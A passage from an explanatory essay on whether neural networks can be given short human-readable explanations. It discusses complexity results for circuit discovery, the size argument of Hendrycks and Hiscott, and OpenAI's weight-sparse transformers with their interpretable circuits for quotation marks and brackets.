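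*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves similar results for the units inside a network. Finding the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the full network on one picture is hard in the same sense. Finding the smallest one that works for every possible picture is probably harder. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallower or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

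Some related problems can be solved quickly. A program can find the units whose activations are above a threshold for one set of pictures and below it for another, which is close to how Le and colleagues found their cat neuron. It can also find a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one unit known to be essential, for example by deleting units one by one until the answer changes, then restoring the last one. That circuit may still contain hundreds of units that contribute nothing.

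Adolfi and colleagues think that this is what many existing methods find. It would explain why circuits are often larger than necessary, or match the network on test pictures but fail on others. They also prove that the one-picture problem is equivalent to a well-known logic puzzle, which existing programs solve reasonably well in practice. Their proofs cover plain layered networks in the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this.

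None of these proofs shows that short explanations don't exist. Biederman took almost 20 years to find a rule for sexing chicks that others then learned in a minute. He could easily test his rule on 18 pictures, but nobody can test a claim about every possible picture. Researchers can still test explanations of networks on samples, but they shouldn't present the result as a guarantee.

### Fitting a large model into a paragraph

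In a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a less formal argument from size. The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation that people could keep in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be around a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, a vastly smaller model might be able to do the same job.

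They accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its main features. But this drops the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that people looking for an explanation tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

The gap in size is much smaller for image classifiers. At four bytes per weight, a ResNet-50 is about 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of a terabyte. The smallest ImageNet networks would be about 100 times as long as a paragraph. The point about rare cases still applies. The owner of an automatic cat flap needs to know which foxes it will let in, and can't learn that from a rule about typical cats.

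The comparison with a paragraph leaves out how much the reader already knows. An explanation can use the single word "whiskers" because the reader can already recognise whiskers. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 object categories and more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

Rao's theory allows for this because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The difference is at most the length of a translator from one language to the other, a constant that Rao calls negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But if one language contains the word "whiskers" and the other only has pixels, the translator has to include a large part of a visual system, which is far longer than a paragraph. So an explanation can be very short if the network's features match ones that the reader already has, but not if the network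 relies on a faint pattern that nobody can see.

An explanation may also cover only part of the model. An explanation of why a network called one photograph a cat doesn't need to include how it recognises ships. The concept bottlenecks that keep most of their accuracy with five concepts per class give short explanations of only the last step.

A complete explanation could be long and still readable if it came in parts that people can understand separately. A programmer can work this way on a large program, reading one function and relying on a one-line summary of the others. The account of InceptionV1's curve units is partly modular in this sense, because the ten units differ mainly in their angle. If the 130,000-word explanation were modular, most readers would need only a few pages of it. However, networks don't always divide so cleanly. InceptionV1 mixes cars into units that respond mainly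 to dogs, so researchers would have to separate the two before they could write a modular explanation.

Rough explanations can be useful too. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post about advanced AI systems, argues that running a complex system is usually the most efficient way to predict what it will do. Simplified models can still make reliable but limited predictions. For example, an ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. A commenter replied that limited predictions can be the important ones. Nobody can predict the next move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

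Physicists do something similar when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. Each unit in a network may be unique too. Lillicrap and Kording add that a rough account of a complicated skill can't perform that skill.

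That objection is fair if the explanation is meant to replace the classifier, but it matters less if the aim is to predict when the classifier will fail. "Older ImageNet networks rely heavily on small details" is too rough for anyone to recognise a cat with, but it correctly predicts that cutting a picture into 36 tiles and shuffling them will reduce those networks' accuracy much more than people's. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour this kind of knowledge. They compare AI researchers to meteorologists, who predict the weather without tracking every molecule, and recommend studying patterns across many units before studying single ones.

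### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using language models that read and write Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each unit had few enough connections for a person to follow.

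They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, with every unit outside the circuit held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

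The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and 12 nodes, which are units or the channels that carry information between units. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, a later part of the model finds the position that the first unit marked and copies the second unit's value. This description is short, in ordinary words and close to complete. Removing the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the model depends on them.

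A second circuit decides whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in ten symbols, an average of 0.2, while a simple list has one, an average of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.15. The circuit can then tell the two lists apart. But if the nested list grows to 40 symbols and still has only two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model is likely to wrongly close it with a single bracket.

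Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found that the full model made it. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. This is strong evidence for the explanation. It also partly answers the worry that short explanations leave out rare cases, because this explanation revealed a rare case.

The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used for comparison.

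Gao and colleagues found that in a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, but they haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Even in the small models, a researcher needed about a day to work out each circuit, and the team had picked three tasks that looked simple.

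Researchers have tried to use sparse models, which are easier to read, to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with a translator at each layer that converts the activations of one into those of the other. If the translation is good enough, the sparse model can stand in for parts of the original. They describe these results as preliminary.

Much of the success may be due to the tasks. Python has an exact rule for quotation marks, which a programmer can write in one line, so a model that has learned the rule can have a small circuit for it. Nobody has written a comparable rule for recognising cats. A sparse image classifier might have equally readable circuits for curves or for windows above wheels, but if Lillicrap and Kording are right that the world is irregular, it would need very many of them to recognise cats as well as an ordinary network does.
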